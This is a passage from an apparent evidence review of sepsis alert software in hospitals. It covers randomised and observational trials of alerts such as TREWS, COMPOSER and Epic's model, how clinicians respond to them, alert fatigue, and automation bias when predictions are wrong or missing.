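| Outcome | Without alerts | With alerts | Adjusted effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital by day 90 | 3.1% | 3.2% | Relative risk 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.8% | 2.9% | Relative risk 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New multidrug-resistant organism | 2.0% | 1.8% | Odds ratio 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
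| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.5% | 0.6% | Odds ratio 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| New kidney replacement therapy | 3.6% | 4.5% | Odds ratio 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| Code blue call | 0.6% | 1.0% | Odds ratio 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |

If we apply the adjusted ratios to the rates on wards without alerts, then for every 1,000 patients, wards with alerts had about 5 fewer deaths and 7 more patients starting kidney replacement therapy, which is mostly dialysis. They also had one or two more *C. difficile* infections and one or two more patients with a code blue, an emergency call usually made for a cardiac arrest.

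Antibiotics seem the most likely cause of the *C. difficile* infections. Among patients who triggered an alert, 80.8% received new antibiotics when staff could see the alert and 72.2% when they could not. However, the two groups as a whole averaged nearly the same number of days without antibiotics (83.8 and 83.9 out of 90), and resistant organisms became less common, so the link isn't certain.

The rise in kidney treatment is harder to explain. Some patients whom the alerts saved may have lived long enough to need dialysis, but 5 extra survivors can't account for all 7 extra patients on dialysis. COVID-19 can damage the kidneys, so the pandemic may explain part of the increase if the statistical model did not fully adjust for it. In that case, though, the model would also have understated the reduction in deaths. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a news summary of the trial, says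 the increase in code blue calls may not reflect more actual cardiac arrests.

Sensible Medicine attributes these complications to the overtreatment expected from a tool less specific than a well-trained doctor, and calls the mortality benefit minuscule. Its estimate that screening 1,000 patients saves one life is wrong because it treats the raw difference of 0.1 percentage points as a benefit, when slightly more screened patients died. Its objection to the trial's main outcome is stronger, because the researchers counted only deaths in hospital. A patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. Patients on wards with alerts had slightly shorter stays (a median of 3.7 days against 3.9), so some of the deaths that the alerts seemed to prevent may have happened at home.

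### Smaller trials

The other randomised trials mostly measured how quickly patients received treatment. At Stanford, researchers randomised 1,123 ward patients individually between November 2014 and March 2015. When a patient met modified criteria for severe sepsis, staff either saw an alert or did not. Three hours later, 35% of one group and 37% of the other had new antibiotic orders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths in hospital within 30 days, transfers to intensive care and long stays did not differ significantly either. The trial's main weakness is that it took place in one hospital where the same staff could treat patients in both groups, so anything they learned from the alerts could have affected how they treated patients without alerts.

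MetroHealth had a better result with Epic's model. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes the trial Tarabichi and colleagues ran in the emergency department from August to December 2019. They analysed 598 patients, 285 with visible alerts and 313 with silent ones. Patients with visible alerts received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others.

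That second outcome combines survival with length of stay, and neither improved significantly by itself (p = 0.086 for hospital deaths and 0.124 for length of stay, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe). The alert went to a pharmacist as well as the doctor, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the software and how much from a second person following up on the antibiotics.

The trial's date means it used version 1 of Epic's model, which did badly in the Michigan test. Tarabichi told Contagion that the Michigan study tested how well the model performs, while his tested whether physicians do better with it. He is right that the answers can differ. Even a model that mostly flags patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis might get antibiotics to them sooner, by reminding someone to give the drugs.

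In Thailand, Kijpaisalratana and colleagues tested a machine-learned alert against a conventional rule-based one in a single emergency department. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review by Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), summarises the trial. The researchers randomised whole shifts, so everyone on a shift worked with the same kind of alert. Of the 256 patients with sepsis on shifts with the learned model, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of the 318 on the other shifts. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the learned model, at 46 minutes rather than 50. Taj and colleagues have some concerns about bias because staff knew which alert they had and the two groups were of quite different sizes.

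The trial closest to true early warning found no benefit. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports this stepped-wedge trial of warning software in four children's emergency departments. The software's models identified children who were not yet in shock but seemed likely to develop it, on arrival and again two hours later. Of 200,354 visits, 1,331 involved suspected sepsis and met the trial's criteria. The child received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of staff first suspecting sepsis in 39.0% of these visits with the software and 38.9% without it.

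The software also did not reduce the number of children who went into shock, although the estimate is very imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 2.46, so the software could have nearly halved the odds of shock or more than doubled them. Staff liked that the alerts were rare, but this limited how much effect the alerts could have.

None of these trials could have settled whether alerts prevent deaths. A simple randomised trial would need about 8,000 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%, the size of benefit that researchers in San Diego reported for COMPOSER. The MetroHealth and Thai trials each had fewer than 600 patients, so their failure to show a drop in deaths is weak evidence that alerts don't prevent them.

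A much larger trial, SEPTIC, has finished, but its results seem to be unpublished. Its registry entry, Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, lists 25,668 patients who met the SIRS criteria, enrolled at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospitals between November 2023 and April 2024. The trial randomly assigned each patient to one of four groups, in which an alert went to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. This design lets the researchers measure the effect of each alert separately and see whether sending both adds anything. Columbia's parallel trial, *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients*, enrolled another 12,284 patients.

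SEPTIC excluded patients if staff had already ordered or carried out sepsis treatment, so it focuses on those an alert could still help. It mainly tests whether alerts speed up treatment. Because it uses SIRS, it won't show whether machine learning does better.

### Prompt and late responders to TREWS

The best-known claims that machine-learned alerts save lives come from non-randomised studies. In 2022 Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS, a system in which clinicians confirm or dismiss each alert. The system monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

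But every patient in this comparison had an alert. The study compares patients whose clinicians responded promptly with those whose clinicians responded late or never, and the two groups could differ in many ways unrelated to TREWS. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients with sepsis have an obvious infection and 10% of them die, while the other 400 have a confusing illness and 20% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the alerts on obvious cases and 30% of those on confusing ones. Even if the alerts saved nobody, mortality would be 12% after prompt confirmation and 17% after late or no confirmation.

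Staffing could produce the same pattern. When one doctor covers three wards at night, responses to alerts are delayed, and so are antibiotics, blood results and everything else. Doctors may also confirm an alert quickly because they already suspected sepsis. If that is true of Mrs Hale's doctor, her survival will count in favour of prompt confirmation even though the doctor didn't need the alert.

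Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. This accounts for differences that the record captures, such as blood pressure or organ function, but not for how obvious the diagnosis was to someone at the bedside or how busy that person was. Bias could also make prompt confirmation appear less beneficial than it is, because doctors tend to go first to the patients who look sickest. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias because of these uncontrolled differences. The study is reasonable evidence that patients do better when someone acts quickly on a correct alert. It can't show how many would have died with no alert at all, because it had no comparison group of patients without one.

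### Before and after COMPOSER

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared patients treated after alerts began with patients from an earlier period without alerts. They studied two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego, where the model, COMPOSER, began sending alerts to nurses in December 2022. Of the 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before, 10.3% died in hospital, compared with 9.5% of the 1,152 in the 145 days after.

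The reported reduction of 17% is larger than this drop because it compares the 9.5% with a forecast of 11.4% for mortality without COMPOSER. Boussina and colleagues based the forecast on the earlier months, taking into account how ill patients were, their other diseases, how busy the departments were, the season and longer trends. More than half of the 1.9-point benefit is therefore a predicted rise in mortality that did not happen. The forecast may well be right, since the period with alerts included a winter, but the observed rate was only just below its 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%.

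Before-and-after studies of alerts can also mislead because an alert can change which patients are recorded as having sepsis. With a screening alert, staff may find milder cases that they would previously have missed or treated as a simple infection. These patients are more likely to survive, so mortality among recorded cases falls even if nobody's outcome changes. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system*, an earlier study at a Saudi hospital, found that cases identified after the alert was introduced had less severe abnormalities than those identified before. Its researchers adjusted for this and still found lower mortality, but they too could adjust only for what was recorded.

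Something similar may have happened in San Diego. The two departments recorded about 7.2 cases of sepsis a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 a day after, an increase of roughly 11%. If the additional patients all had mild sepsis and would have survived anyway, mortality among the rest was about 10.5%, almost the same as before. The increase could equally be seasonal. The median SOFA score and lactate level at the onset of sepsis did not change, which is some evidence that the patients were about as ill as before.

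Two further findings are relevant to whether the alert caused the improvement. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves many poor and uninsured patients, and not at the other, a specialist centre. Patients also received antibiotics sooner when the nurse responded to the alert by choosing to notify a doctor immediately. Boussina and colleagues suggest this as a plausible explanation for the improvement, but the comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS one, because nurses are more likely to call a doctor at once about a patient who obviously has an infection.

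Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not look at what happened to patients who triggered an alert but did not have sepsis. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month. Taj and colleagues give it a positive predictive value of 20%, and if that figure is per alert, about 190 a month were false. Some of those patients may have received antibiotics they didn't need. The TREWS, MetroHealth and Thai analyses also covered only patients with sepsis, so they can't show whether any lives saved outweighed harm to other patients. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, argues that hospitals should judge alerts partly by whether they make overtreatment worse.

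### Epic's model in 2026

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) counted every patient, covering 101,138 inpatient encounters in one health system that made Epic's alerts visible in August 2024. Its researchers trained models on the earlier encounters to predict what would have happened to the later patients without the alerts. The models predicted that 1.82% would die, and 1.21% did. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted (43.5% of encounters against 47.0%), as was the researchers' measure of harm from overtreatment. On these figures, the alerts saved lives and reduced unnecessary drug use.

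The reduction in deaths is too large to be a credible effect of sepsis alerts. It amounts to a third of all inpatient deaths, and only about a third of patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis. If the share was similar in this health system, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death of a patient with sepsis.

Much of the difference more likely comes from a change in which patients the study counted. It included about 195 encounters a day before the alerts and only 111 a day afterwards. Whatever the cause, this drop makes it doubtful that the later patients were comparable with the earlier ones. A healthier group would have fewer deaths, shorter stays and fewer antibiotics even without alerts. The period with alerts also lasted only four months.

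*Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, a conference abstract, suggests that alerts built on Epic's software can come early and still make little difference. Among 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis, a customised alert fired before the first antibiotic order in 78% of cases, but doctors did not order antibiotics any sooner.

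### Machine learning compared with simple rules

The evidence doesn't show that machine-learned systems save more lives than simple scores, although they are usually more accurate. The largest randomised trial used qSOFA, a simple score with low sensitivity. For learned systems, the main claims of lower mortality rest on comparisons of prompt and late responders, and of patients before and after the system was introduced. Boussina and colleagues cite one randomised trial in which a learned system reduced deaths, but it had only 142 patients. A trial that small can reach statistical significance only if the apparent effect is very large, so a significant result probably exaggerates the benefit.

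Studies of simpler tools report reductions of about the same size. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined the records of 718,000 patients in four groups of English hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospitals introduced sepsis screening tools. But deaths had already been falling. After the researchers adjusted for that trend, the reduction was significant in two of the three hospital groups that had introduced a tool. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues, found that mortality was 22% lower with electronic alerts. That is close to the figures for SCREEN, COMPOSER and TREWS, though those systems differ greatly in how well they detect sepsis.

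The figures may agree because the response to an alert matters more than the algorithm. SCREEN required a nurse and a physician to acknowledge each alert, MetroHealth brought in a pharmacist, and COMPOSER prompted the nurse to choose the next step. Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on how hospitals route and act on alerts as on the model's accuracy. The figures may also agree because the studies share the same flaws, such as changes in the patient population over time and alerts that added milder cases to the count. The available studies can't separate the two explanations, though the second probably accounts for at least part of the agreement.

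The evidence that machine learning speeds up treatment is somewhat better. The Thai trial compared a learned model directly with a rule, and the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour was 8 percentage points higher with the model. Faster antibiotics could matter for a patient in septic shock. But this is one trial in one emergency department, and it can't show whether fewer patients died. To find that out, researchers would have to randomise hospitals or wards between a learned model and a simple rule, with the same staff response to both. They would need many more than 8,000 patients with sepsis, because the difference between two kinds of alert is likely to be smaller than the difference between an alert and none.

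## How do doctors and nurses respond to the alerts?

Hospitals differ in whom they ask to respond to sepsis alerts. In the two Houston emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, both doctors and nurses got a pop-up alert, but only when they opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached the threshold.

Penn State's Hershey Medical Center also used an alert that appeared when a doctor opened the chart. It was rule-based and reappeared each time the chart was opened while the patient met the criteria. The doctor could continue into the chart without acting, open a "sepsis advisor" that offered tests and antibiotics to order, or record why the patient did not need treatment (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026, *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*).

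In San Diego, COMPOSER alerts the nurse first. Brooks explains in an article for Relias Media that emergency nurses there look after at most four patients each, while a doctor may have more than a dozen. The nurse may know that tests for sepsis are already under way, or that something else explains the abnormal results. If the nurse is still concerned, the doctor gets a direct message. Otherwise, the doctor sees only a small blue cross in the record.

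In Duke's Sepsis Watch program, a nurse monitors the model's output for all emergency department patients, reviews the records of those at high risk and telephones the doctor, who decides on treatment. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, an interview study at Duke, describes this as a new role that needs its own skills. The study found that human communication was valuable, but that information did not always flow well and staff had gaps in their understanding of the program. A phone call is harder to ignore than a pop-up and lets the doctor reply that treatment has started, but it takes up a trained nurse's time.

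### How clinicians responded to TREWS

The most detailed figures on responses come from a 2022 study in *Nature Medicine* by Henry and colleagues, a companion to the mortality study by Adams and colleagues. Henry's team counted how often clinicians at five Johns Hopkins hospitals evaluated an alert between April 2018 and March 2020. Evaluating an alert meant recording whether the patient seemed to have sepsis.

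Smith, in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, summarises the main results for the American Medical Association: clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those as sepsis. They evaluated 53% of all alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues also worked out from the records which patients had sepsis, and their figures give these approximate counts:

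| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |
| Clinician evaluated the alert | 7,600 | 20,600 | 28,243 |
| Clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |

Clinicians judged the alerts for themselves rather than approving them automatically. They confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients with sepsis and about 25% of those for other patients. A quarter of all patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with half of those whose alert a clinician confirmed. However, clinicians evaluated but did not confirm the alerts of about 2,200 patients with sepsis. Some of those judgements may have been right at the time, because a patient can develop sepsis after the alert.

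Henry and colleagues studied what predicted a response to alerts on 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within a day of it. Clinicians evaluated 80% of these alerts within three hours. Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than others to do so. Clinicians were also more likely to respond promptly if they had recently used TREWS, if the alert came during the day shift, or if the patient was over 70. Apart from age, patient characteristics made no significant difference to whether clinicians evaluated the alert.

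Henry and colleagues examined 2,463 promptly evaluated alerts on patients with sepsis who went on to have a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29%. Dismissals were more likely in the evening and at night, and when the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis, or was severely ill in ways that made the case complex. Clinicians were therefore more likely to dismiss an alert in the confusing cases, where a correct warning would be most useful.

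When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's antibiotics were ordered 1.85 hours sooner than when no one did. Like the mortality result, this compares prompt responses with late ones, so it doesn't show that the alert caused the earlier orders.

The high response rate may have several causes. Kathleen Blake, an adviser to the American Medical Association whom Smith quotes, credits the system's display of the factors behind each alert. Educators also met clinicians at each hospital before launch and recruited local advocates for the system. The study can't separate these influences from the accuracy of the alerts. Henry, the senior author Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins have a financial interest in TREWS through a licence agreement with Bayesian Health.

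### Where the 13% figure comes from

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives a much lower figure for Epic's sepsis model, but the source it cites does not support it. The paper states that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, citing *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024). That study compared six scores for general deterioration at Yale New Haven Health. Epic's sepsis model was not one of them, and the results do not include an acknowledgement rate.

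According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale, reported that Epic's sepsis model had fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff had acknowledged 13% of the alerts. These figures seem to come from a webinar sponsored by AgileMD, which sells eCART, the competing system that Yale adopted. Sepsis Alliance's event page, *AgileMD Sponsored Webinar*, states that the sponsor determined the content.

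The figure may still be correct, since Johnson works at Yale and was describing Yale's experience. But the recap doesn't define acknowledging an alert or say whether repeat alerts on the same patient counted separately. With about 460 alerts a day, there were probably many repeats.

The 89% for TREWS is a share of patients with an alert, while Yale's 13% is a share of alerts, so the two can't be compared directly. If each patient triggers eight alerts and a nurse responds only to the first, the response rate is 100% by patient but 12.5% by alert. AgileMD's comparison has the same problem, because it compares the 13% with the more than 90% of patients with raised eCART scores for whom Yale's nurses completed a sepsis screen or recorded how worried they were. Yale's staff probably ignored most of Epic's alerts, but they may have overlooked a much smaller share of the patients.

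An acknowledgement is also weaker evidence that a nurse considered sepsis when it is compulsory, as it was in the SCREEN trial. A nurse who has to click before continuing may do so without thinking about the alert.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many false or unhelpful alerts. The number of false alerts for each true one depends on the system and on how often it repeats its alerts. TREWS flagged about four patients for each one with sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues found that version 2 of Epic's model flagged about seven stays for each one with sepsis. When they assessed predictions throughout the stay, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse who spent five minutes on each of those 25 alerts would spend about two hours to find the true one.

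An emergency physician interviewed for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that emergency doctors already face more than 20 interruptions an hour. The physician said that inaccurate alerts on top of these become background noise.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 admission, after nurses complained of too many alerts. The influx of COVID-19 patients may have made the model less accurate. But according to the study, even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff and other resources are short.

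Poorly designed systems can produce alerts that have little to do with sepsis. At the children's intensive care unit described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the alerts. The software also kept alerting unless the bedside nurse filled in a second form exactly as its designers intended.

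Most evidence of alert fatigue consists of complaints, which don't show that staff respond less. The TREWS study measured responses and found that clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. Clinicians might also respond less because they are busy, but a high number of admissions did not have a significant effect. This makes fatigue a somewhat more likely explanation than workload alone.

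### Silencing repeat alerts

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to limit fatigue, but the muting period varies widely. A participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues thought that staff could silence Epic's alert for 15 or 30 minutes before it fired again. Wong and colleagues simulated muting repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

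A long window can also hide the alert that matters, as it did in a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues. In their hospitals, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Sepsis also began within 12 hours in 72% of cases. An eight-hour window that starts soon after arrival therefore covers much of the time when sepsis is most likely to begin.

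Suppose Mrs Hale's fast pulse had triggered an alert when she arrived at two o'clock, and the nurse had reasonably judged that she didn't have sepsis. If the software blocked repeat alerts for eight hours, it would not warn staff when her blood pressure fell at a quarter to four, or at any time before ten that night, however high her score went. If it blocked them for only 30 minutes, staff would get the second warning on time, but they would also get many more alerts about patients who never develop sepsis.

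Both studies only simulated the eight-hour window, so they can't show whether staff pay more attention when there are fewer alerts. At Penn State, staff could silence the alert by recording a reason for not treating the patient or by signing orders in the advisor. But the screen did not show these options, and 45% of the trainees who knew of the alert did not know any way to silence it.

### When clinicians already know

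Ostermayer and colleagues suggest that alerts add to fatigue when they arrive after the doctor has made the diagnosis, and doctors' own accounts agree.

Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and one nurse, with 4 to 17 years of experience, at a hospital that used Epic's sepsis module. All six had come to ignore it. An emergency physician said that following the tool would put doctors three to four hours behind their own diagnoses. Some participants said the alert came after they had already recorded a diagnosis of sepsis and started ordering tests and antibiotics. Hospital policy still required somebody to respond to the alerts.

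The clinicians also objected that many alerts were inaccurate, that they couldn't tell why one patient scored higher than another, and that the score didn't help them decide what to do next. The module listed how much each factor contributed to the score, but only one of the six clinicians knew, because the list was hard to find in the interface. One emergency physician said that the tool was right most of the time but still not useful. Better accuracy alone might therefore not have satisfied these clinicians.

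Zhang and colleagues conclude that the module competes with doctors by offering a final diagnosis, when they would rather have help with earlier steps such as choosing tests. Six people recruited through the researchers' contacts can't show how common this view is. The researchers were also designing a replacement for the module, so they had reason to look for its faults. (They give a figure of 13% as well, but it describes the module's accuracy and has nothing to do with Yale's acknowledgement rate.)

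Doctors in training had similar complaints in the Penn State survey. Hijjawi and Ssentongo invited 673 residents and fellows in March 2022, and 92 replied. Of the 80 who knew of the sepsis alert, 77.5% found it unhelpful and 62.5% reported excessive alerts that caused fatigue. Of the 67 who considered the alert or the advisor unhelpful, 75% complained about alerts for patients who did not have sepsis, and 69% complained about alerts for patients already receiving sepsis treatment. A third of those who knew of the alert had also heard about it from a nurse, so the same redundant warning could interrupt them twice.

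Only 13.7% of the people surveyed responded, so the results probably overrepresent those the alert annoyed. Still, 54% of all respondents agreed that a well-designed tool could improve care, so most weren't opposed to sepsis software in general.

Clinicians who use machine-learning systems are sometimes more positive. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, found that nurses and acute care doctors saw these systems as partners in diagnosis but made the final decision themselves. They valued predictions most when a patient's data were hard to interpret or when the alert came with specific actions. They also thought their intuition and what they saw at the bedside gave them an advantage over the software.

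*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, based on interviews with 20 clinicians at a community hospital, also emphasises partnership with the system. The hospital had used a rule-based sepsis pop-up before it introduced TREWS, so its clinicians had experience of both.

### What ignored alerts mean for skill

The software is unlikely to weaken the skill of doctors who ignore its alerts and look for sepsis as they always have. One physician told Zhang and colleagues that he glances at the colour of the risk score and then follows the mental routine he has used for years. The number of doctors who lose skill by depending on the system therefore cannot exceed the number who take notice of it.

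The limit is probably low at the hospital Zhang and colleagues studied and much higher at the Johns Hopkins hospitals. A doctor who opens an alert, examines the patient and decides against sepsis is still practising diagnosis, and clinicians did not confirm most of the alerts they evaluated. The 89% response rate for TREWS therefore does not mean that 89% of clinicians depended on it. None of these studies measured how well clinicians recognised sepsis before an alert or without one.

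Counting responses to alerts can underestimate how much a warning system affects doctors. A doctor may dismiss every alert and still feel reassured when none appears. At Duke, an emergency doctor who never looks at Sepsis Watch might become less watchful because a nurse will call if something is wrong. Researchers would need to find out whether clinicians have stopped looking for sepsis themselves, which they can't learn from a record of clicks.

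Alerts that staff ignore leave clinicians' skill intact only because they have so little influence on care. If a hospital's alerts are accurate and early enough for doctors to trust, they can help more patients, but more doctors may also come to depend on them.

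## What happens when the system is wrong or stays silent?

Automation bias can lead a doctor into two different errors. An error of commission is acting on a false alert, such as ordering antibiotics for a patient with heart failure when nothing except the alert points to an infection. An error of omission is failing to act because the system has given no alert. Suppose Mrs Hale's doctor sees her at twenty past two, notices that no alert has appeared and decides that she can wait. The system correctly warns of sepsis at a quarter to four, but her treatment then starts almost an hour and a half later than it could have.

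Errors of commission, in which doctors act on a wrong alert, probably happen on real wards. In the SCREEN trial, staff prescribed new antibiotics more often to patients who triggered an alert when the alert was visible. Some of the additional patients treated presumably had no infection. But their doctors may have examined them and decided to treat as a precaution rather than blindly following the alert, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the difference was due to automation bias.

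### Reassurance from a missing alert

When a doctor wrongly follows an alert, the record shows the alert, an antibiotic order and perhaps a negative culture two days later. When the absence of an alert falsely reassures a doctor, the record may show no sign of the error. Sepsis-3 studies don't count patients whose sepsis nobody suspected. Even if a doctor makes the diagnosis later, the record won't show whether the delay came from false reassurance, a busy shift or a confusing illness.

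A missing alert gives doctors some reassurance, but largely because sepsis is rare. In the Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, only 399 of the 27,469 stays without a flag involved sepsis, or 1.5%. A doctor who took a missing alert to mean no sepsis would be right more than 98% of the time, compared with almost 97% for a doctor who assumed that no patient ever had sepsis.

A missing alert is much weaker evidence about a patient who already looks ill. Suppose a doctor examines someone and puts the chance of sepsis at 20%. The Boston system missed 38% of septic patients and correctly left 87.6% of the others unflagged. If it is equally accurate for patients who look ill, the chance of sepsis without an alert is:

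(0.20 × 0.38) ÷ [(0.20 × 0.38) + (0.80 × 0.876)] ≈ 0.10

A one in ten chance of sepsis is still far too high to ignore.

The absence of an alert is least informative early in a visit. Zhang and colleagues note that when a doctor first sees a patient, many vital signs and laboratory results don't exist yet or aren't in the record. The definition of sepsis can also delay alerts. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, the surveyed clinicians wanted to start antibiotics about seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. A system that predicts onset four hours ahead would work as designed and still not have alerted by then.

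Whether errors of omission do more harm overall depends on how often each kind of error occurs. The Boston system produced 3,832 false flags and missed 399 septic patients. Suppose one in ten false flags led to unnecessary antibiotics, and one in ten missed patients was treated late because the system's silence reassured doctors who would otherwise have recognised the sepsis. Then 383 patients would receive unnecessary antibiotics and 40 would be treated late. The omissions would do more harm only if late treatment was more than roughly ten times as harmful as an unnecessary course of antibiotics. That is plausible for patients going into septic shock and less so for those with milder sepsis.

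### Experiments with sepsis treatment advice

The sepsis experiments described here tested advice about treatment, usually doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The clinicians already knew or suspected that the patient had sepsis, so these studies show how they respond to questionable advice, but not whether a missing alert reassures them.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from real records. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw recommendations from the AI Clinician, a model that learned from past patients which doses were followed by the fewest deaths. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what most doctors had done.

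Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Twelve accepted parts of it and rejected or delayed others, for example accepting the fluids but rejecting the vasopressor or putting it off for an hour or two. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and tended to accept when they were unsure. Only two followed at least part of the advice every time. Overall, clinicians chose the same treatment as the model in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, and 33% when they didn't. Nobody knows which treatment was best for these patients, so the study can't show whether the clinicians trusted the model too much or too little.

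*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether doctors catch dangerous advice. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the physician chose doses and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. Two of the six recommendations were deliberately unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. After each recommendation, the physician said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out.

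Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would therefore have gone ahead, or about 6 if senior colleagues had stopped them whenever a physician asked for a second opinion. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that extreme doses may be easier to catch than the errors a real system would make. The physicians were also under no time pressure and had chosen their own doses before they saw the advice, whereas a doctor in a crowded emergency department may see an alert before seeing the patient.

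The explanations that came with the recommendations didn't seem to help physicians catch the errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the same physicians looked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 times, against 704 when it was safe), but not noticeably more often at the explanations. With so few physicians, the study could have missed a real difference in how often they looked at the explanations.

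A larger experiment suggests that poor advice can sometimes do little harm. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five specialists had rated every treatment in advance. Physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time when they saw a single recommendation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who saw a recommendation still clearly did better than if they had always followed it, which would have given them a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time.

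Physicians often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and when the advice was poor, this usually worked better than a treatment further from it. Some physicians also said that disagreeing with the software made them think harder about the patient. But they did not fully resist bad advice. The share choosing exactly the recommended treatment rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not significantly larger when the advice was good.

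Another group in the experiment saw a list of treatments to avoid. When this list was poor, the share of physicians choosing a treatment on it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, so the software could also discourage physicians from using treatments that would have helped. This is the sepsis result closest to an error of omission, but a warning against a treatment is very different from a missing alert.

### Wrong predictions in other diagnoses

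The best evidence on both kinds of error comes from research on acute respiratory failure, in which a patient's lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. In a 2023 vignette study in *JAMA*, University of Michigan researchers found that systematically biased predictions made clinicians less accurate at diagnosing the causes of this condition. Explaining the predictions to the clinicians did not restore their accuracy.

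Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues then tested whether it helps to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025). They recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states and gave each nine written cases based on real patients. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. A patient could need any combination of the three, or none.

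Everyone did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The results for the diseases with wrong or withheld scores were:

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
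|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
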